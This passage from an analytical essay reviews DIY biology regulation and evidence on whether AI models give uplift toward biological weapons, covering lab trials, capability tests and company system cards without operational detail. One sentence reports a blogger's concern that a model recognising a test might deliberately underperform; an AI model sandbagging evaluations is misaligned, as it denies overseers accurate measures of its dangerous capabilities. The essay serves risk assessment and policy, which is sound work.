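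Asilomar dealt with biosafety but not biosecurity, and the evidence on DIY laboratories is also mostly about biosafety. Safety training and containment levels prevent accidents, but someone planning harm could take the training and ignore the containment rules. Screening and partnered work do make deliberate misuse harder, though only in a laboratory that the person has chosen to join.

### A warning label in California

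A California law on amateur gene editing shows how an exaggerated picture can shape policy. Technology Networks' *First CRISPR Law* described it, when it passed in July 2019, as the first law to address CRISPR, a cheap and fairly simple gene-editing technique. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 180* (2019) begins with findings about "amateur use". One finding mentions that research teams have recreated extinct viruses from scratch, so again professionals' work is presented as a reason to worry about amateurs.

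The rule that follows is much narrower. Anyone selling a "gene therapy kit" in California must state on the website and the package that the kit is not for self-administration. The text doesn't restrict who may buy a kit or edit genes, and its operative part doesn't mention pathogens.

It isn't clear that the law applied to any product on sale. Regalado, in *Don't change your DNA at home, says America's first CRISPR law*, was unsure that any such kit existed. According to a report reposted by the Spastic Paraplegia Foundation, *New law requires not for humans label added to DIY CRISPR kits* (2019), Senator Ling Ling Chang, who wrote the bill, gave as an example a kit from The Odin, a company run by the biohacker Josiah Zayner. That kit edits bacteria, and the law defines gene therapy as administering genetic material "for therapeutic use", so her example seems to fall outside it. The US Food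 and Drug Administration had already said that selling gene therapy products for self-administration was illegal, as recorded in the law's findings.

Some later coverage made the law sound much tougher than it is. The Conversation's *From coronavirus tests to open-source insulin and beyond* (2020) said it forbade using such kits outside professional laboratories. A policymaker relying on that account would think California had banned home gene editing.

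There is a reasonable case for the label. Biohackers had experimented on themselves in public, and a warning takes little effort to add and might stop someone from copying them. But it would not stop a person who wanted to recreate a virus.

### What later studies found

Wexler and colleagues had an unusually good chance to watch DIY biologists handle a real hazard during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many gathered on an online platform called Just One Giant Lab. The researchers analysed about 1,300 pages of material, mostly messages from March to August 2020, and interviewed 31 people. Early on, some participants proposed collecting swabs, which could have brought the virus into their laboratories, but others quickly objected. Within about a month, a ten-member volunteer board, including a former president of the largest international biosafety association, had published 15 pages of guidelines.

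This supports Sundaram's view that the community takes safety seriously. The evidence that the guidelines changed anyone's behaviour is much weaker. The board could only advise, and it had become inactive before the end of the year. Nine of the 12 project members interviewed knew about the guidelines, but eight of those nine had received a small grant that required them to tick a box agreeing to follow the guidelines. The other three had received no grant. None of the 12 mentioned using the guidelines, and most projects never got far enough for biosafety to matter.

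The platform's leaders also had to decide whether to take on a project that had published instructions for a self-administered Covid-19 vaccine. They did not take it on, although interviewees disagreed about how firmly they refused. Two interviewees thought the guidelines had made refusal easier. Wexler and colleagues warn that people excluded from a community may carry on in isolation, where nobody can advise them. Compulsory licences could have the same effect.

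For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022. Canada comes closest to what Sundaram recommends. Its public health agency held national meetings for DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020 and relies largely on self-regulation, and the Canadian interviewees praised it highly. In Britain, most interviewees had never heard from a regulator. By 2022 only two British community laboratories, in London and Cambridge, had the formal notification required for genetic modification work. Others had become what some members called "zombie spaces", which looked active online but didn't answer messages, even from regulators.

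Voluntary safeguards in DIY biology depend on volunteers' spare time and on outside money, and both can run out. DIYbio's *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, a free service that let amateurs put questions to professional biosafety officers, has closed, and a code of conduct on a dormant website offers little protection. An assessor who gives credit for these safeguards therefore needs to check that they are still running.

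The sources also disagree about who DIY biologists are. Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* (2017) says that most have little or no formal training. In Eireiner's 2021 survey, 76% had or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences. The gap may partly arise because Brookings includes "enthusiasts" and "followers", and because people with degrees may have been keener to answer an academic's questionnaire. A trained membership isn't wholly reassuring, because trained biologists know more about safety but are also better able to make something dangerous.

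### People whom interviews miss

Laboratories that publish codes and grant interviews may well be the careful ones. *Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025) combines the interviews with the survey of 152 people. Eireiner concedes that recruiting through events and online forums probably favoured the well connected, and that people working alone or at home may be underrepresented. That could be a large omission in Canada, where home laboratories are a key part of the movement.

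Better recruitment would not fully solve the problem, because people with dangerous intentions are rare. Suppose a survey reached 152 DIY biologists at random, all of them answered honestly, and none had dangerous intentions. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 2% of all DIY biologists could still have them. The movement's main online group had over 5,100 members in 2022, and 2% of that is about 100 people. The true number may be zero, but a sample of this size could not rule out 100. A real survey would rule out even less, because a would-be attacker would lie or decline to take part.

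Practitioners are much better witnesses to ordinary practice because they know which experiments fail, how long newcomers take to train and whether anyone enforces the rules. One of Eireiner's Canadian interviewees admitted that DIY biology had potential but had produced no research breakthroughs. Such testimony is useful evidence against a claim that amateurs in general can make pathogens, but it is little help in judging what a skilled person working alone could do.

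*DIY biology a risk in the making*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technical barriers are falling, that people can learn skills in a community laboratory and use them elsewhere, and that risk is concentrated where rules are lightest. It cites an illegal home laboratory in Las Vegas. That case shows that a laboratory can operate outside the rules, but not that a hobbyist could make a pandemic virus. Kolodziejczyk and Malone give an example of norms that came late. In 2016, a student team in iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition, tried to build a gene drive and failed. The competition extended its safety policy to cover gene drives and forbid their release only after that attempt.

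The critics are right about lone actors, but that doesn't justify tighter rules for community laboratories, since a lone actor can work elsewhere. Screening orders at companies that make DNA would reach people who never join a laboratory. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reported in April 2026 that no country yet required this screening, though several legislatures had proposals. That September, California's governor signed a separate law on gene synthesis, *Assembly Bill No. 1864* (2026).

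## Assessing whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build

Fears about amateur biologists rested on the idea that cheap equipment and written instructions are enough to make a pathogen. AI has revived that idea, because a chatbot can also answer questions when an experiment goes wrong. Sundaram examines it in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats: hype, hazard and governance*, an article on a University of Cambridge website for engineering biology. The article is undated, but its newest sources are from 2025, including a report from March. She thinks the feared scenario needs to be analysed carefully before anyone can say how large the risk is, though she does not dismiss the risk.

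The argument is about "uplift", which is how much more harm a person could do with a tool than without it. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look.

### Which AI, which stage, which actor, what motive

Sundaram starts by asking what kind of AI people mean, partly to counter a "tendency to imbue AI with near-magical qualities". People use large language models, which power chatbots, for explanations and advice. Biological design tools are narrower systems that generate designs for things such as new proteins. The claim that "AI can make bioweapons" covers both, which makes it too vague to test. An assessor can, however, test whether a particular chatbot helps beginners with a particular laboratory task. Her objection applies equally to the flat claim that AI can't help.

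The two kinds of tool are becoming harder to separate. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether general-purpose agents can recreate specialised tools from limited public information, and describes the test in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

An assessor also has to say which stage of weapons development the tool would help with. Sundaram thinks AI could well affect design, the stage that many assessments focus on. But a design is a prediction that somebody has to test repeatedly in the real world. In her example, a drug-discovery model predicted toxic molecules but not whether they would be stable, and plenty of toxins were already known.

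The benefit also depends on the user. Sundaram points to what people can already do and to their "absorptive capacity", or how well they can take in and use outside knowledge. Participants at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) drew a similar distinction. Some worried that chatbots would spread knowledge to more people, while others worried that design tools would enable already sophisticated actors to do more. A state laboratory might gain little from a chatbot's explanation of basic technique but a good deal from a better design tool.

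Her remaining question is who would want to cause this kind of harm, and why. Most research since 2024 concerns chatbots and people without expertise, so it provides little evidence about experts using design tools and almost none about motive.

### Tacit knowledge and the step into the laboratory

Sundaram is cautious mainly because building a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill. Instructions from a chatbot are therefore unlikely to be enough to produce a usable weapon. She calls the move from the computer to the physical world a "significant pinch point". She argues that assessments of biological weapons have often overlooked tacit knowledge, although scholars have written about it for decades.

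However, she thinks two developments might together erode the barrier. Biologists are trying to standardise and automate their work for good reasons, including safety and reproducibility, and AI could train people interactively rather than just give them a list of steps. Kathleen Vogel notes that some people already see automated cloud laboratories as a possible route to remote weapons production.

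Tacit knowledge offers more or less reassurance depending on which skills the term covers. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a protocol reliably in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They also point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

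This correction is useful and applies to Sundaram's article, which mostly treats tacit knowledge as one thing. Jia and colleagues go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The number of biology graduates shows that many people can learn laboratory work, usually with teachers and working equipment, but it doesn't establish that claim because it doesn't show how often a beginner working alone could complete a long project.

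### Two studies of earlier tools

Sundaram relies on two assessments in particular. The first is a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for RAND, a US research organisation. They had 36 people, with expertise ranging from none to considerable, act as attackers in small teams and write plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Specialists then judged how viable the plans were. Compared with the internet-only teams, scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

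Sundaram says the models did not explicitly generate detailed weapons instructions but did offer guidance and context for planning. She infers that AI may not transform the risk but could still erode the barriers of tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity. The study can't really support the claim about tacit knowledge, because the teams wrote plans and did no laboratory work. It also tested models from 2023 with their safeguards on, and refusals hampered some participants.

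*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, likewise concluded that the available studies were immature and that current tools posed no immediate risk. That evidence soon became outdated. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published the second assessment in March 2025, in a report commissioned by the Defense Department. They reviewed the state of the technology rather than running an experiment. Of the three uses of AI they considered, they judged only one, designing biomolecules such as toxins, to be possible with current or near-term tools. They judged that these tools could not make a known pathogen more harmful or design a new virus from scratch, and they knew of no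 datasets that could train a model to do either. They added that even advanced tools do not necessarily remove the obstacles to turning a digital design into a physical product.

### Moulange's case that the barrier is falling

Six months later, researchers posted a preprint that cast doubt on the National Academies' view of virus design. They took a model trained on the genomes of many kinds of organism and trained it further on about 15,000 genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They gave it the beginnings of known genomes and had it write the rest. When they made the resulting viruses in the laboratory, a number of them worked. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made the preprint central to his argument in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said the most unusual of the viruses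 differed by about 7% from anything known in nature, and that some outperformed the best natural ones.

The work appeared in *Science* in 2026, but it is debatable how novel the viruses are. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026) compares the work to training a model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of one poem, and then prompting it with that poem's opening line. On this view, the model learned one family of viruses very well and produced variations on it.

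Even so, the National Academies' conclusion needs a qualification, because AI has written complete, working genomes for simple viruses. Nobody has shown the same for a virus that infects people. The experiment also fits Sundaram's point about physical testing, since trained scientists had to build the viruses to find out which designs worked.

Moulange's evidence on tacit knowledge comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed. Each question describes or shows a failed experiment, and the test-taker has to explain what went wrong. Individual experts scored about 22% on questions in their own areas, teams of experts scored about 40%, and the best AI system of early 2025 scored roughly 45%. Moulange concludes that tacit knowledge is no longer an insurmountable barrier for AI, and he complains that many security specialists who still rely on that barrier have never heard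 of the test. Sundaram's article doesn't mention the test.

The test weakens the broad claim that text can't convey know-how, because troubleshooting is among the harder parts of tacit knowledge and models are good at the written version. But the experts who scored 22% are working virologists, so competent laboratory work can't require a high score, and a high score may not be enough for it. Moulange acknowledges that the test can't cover physical skills such as handling a pipette. When asked whether scientists benefit from AI in this way, he could offer only anecdotes, mostly about doctoral students.

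### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from the trial whose results forecasters had tried to predict. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with safety training but no technical help. Their five tasks used a harmless virus and modelled parts of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

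Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (80% compared with 63%). The AI group also tended to get further before failing, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

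Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but poor evidence that they had no effect.

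Parts of the trial support Sundaram. Access to a capable model did not turn beginners into competent virologists, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This suggests people learn some techniques best by watching them. But more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can pick up basic skills fairly quickly.

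*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates the result further. It reports a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' notebooks and chat transcripts from one task. The task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so the manual work looked like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have succeeded. The success rate for the manual part was therefore up to 41% (12 out of 29), about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

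Those 29 may have been the most able participants, so the 41% success rate could overstate how well beginners in general would do, and 17 of them still failed. But much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they think a new trial could show more uplift. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that the physical step will keep holding people back.

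AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared beginners with and without language models on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant questions, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. According to a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. They still did worse than the models did alone, which suggests that beginners often fail to recognise a good answer. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so 4.16 and 1.4 can't be compared exactly. Still, the contrast supports Sundaram's advice to assess each stage separately.

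Laboratory trials also lag behind new AI models. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time companies had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a trial every six months and new designs for studying experts. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had a stocked laboratory and hourly pay, which an attacker would not have, but an attacker could also spend longer than the trial's eight weeks or recruit someone with experience.

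### What the AI companies report

AI companies publish their own assessments in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI uses a scale on which "High" means, broadly, that a model could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Critical" means that a model could help experts develop dangerous new threats, or could do the whole job without people. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could provide that level of help.

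OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) again rates the company's newest models High for biology and chemistry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), notes that scores on the tests for High fell slightly from the previous model, with a little progress on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but isn't confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

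OpenAI also had two leading experts in pandemic science try to get ideas for new threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. Two people are a small panel. They also used simple, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so their finding is weaker evidence about what an expert could get from the model.

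Outside testing also shows high ability and slow recent change. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points above its predecessor and far above the experts' 21.6%. It did better than its predecessor on some other biology tests and worse on others, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change.

Written tests of this kind still leave out much of practical lab work. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), OpenAI introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests that use tidy figures from published papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary work. The GPT-6.2 card also includes a simulation of several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms, in which the model had to design experiments, operate instruments and recover from mistakes.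 OpenAI has not set a score on this simulation that would indicate worrying uplift. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it is more relevant to Sundaram's concern about automation than to a beginner in a garage.

Anthropic has tested people with more training. Its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an exercise in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans with or without the model. Those with it scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although graders considered none of the plans fully viable. Like the RAND study, this exercise measured planning, but AI made a clear difference, so RAND's finding that models added little to an internet search no longer describes the best systems, at least for experts. The result supports Sundaram's insistence on asking who the user is, and suggests that trials of beginners may be testing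 the wrong people.

A High rating is a decision to apply stronger safeguards, not a measure of how many more people could build a weapon. Turning test results into a figure for risk, as Righetti and the 2025 expert survey did, takes a good deal of judgement.

### Motive, law and the norm against biological weapons

Uplift trials don't measure motive, because the researchers choose the goal and pay people to pursue it. Moulange accepts that few people want to cause mass harm with biology, but stresses that some do. The Soviet Union very likely produced viable biological weapons in large quantities. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to develop them and made basic mistakes, and he thinks AI could now help a group avoid some of those mistakes. He also cites public testimony to a US Senate committee that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use such weapons.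 Outsiders can't examine those records, so they can't judge how common that desire is.

Sundaram argues that a biological weapon designed with AI is as illegal as any other. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention also matters because engineered organisms can produce toxic chemicals. Both treaties define what they ban by its purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion, so governments do not need to amend them each time a new tool appears.

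She is right about this, but a ban that depends on the purpose of research is hard to enforce when the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such research can also be legitimate, and a chat log may not reveal the scientist's aim. The biological convention has no inspectorate to investigate, whereas the chemical convention has a permanent technical secretariat, which is studying the effects of AI. Sundaram notes that members of the biological convention have been considering a way to review new science, and that AI might help detect violations and trace an attack to its source.

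Sundaram's most unusual concern is that AI could change what people want. People already use it to shape opinion about health, and she suggests someone could use it to make biological weapons seem useful or necessary, which might erode the norm against them. For example, a government could flood social media with false claims that a rival has such weapons, to make building its own look like self-defence. Sundaram presents this only as a possibility, and the works she cites are about disinformation and AI's influence on narratives in general. None of the trials or system cards described here tests it. Researchers could start by measuring whether AI-written arguments make people more willing to accept biological weapons, and whether the effect lasts. However, a shift in public opinion would matter only if it reached the officials and scientists who could act on it.
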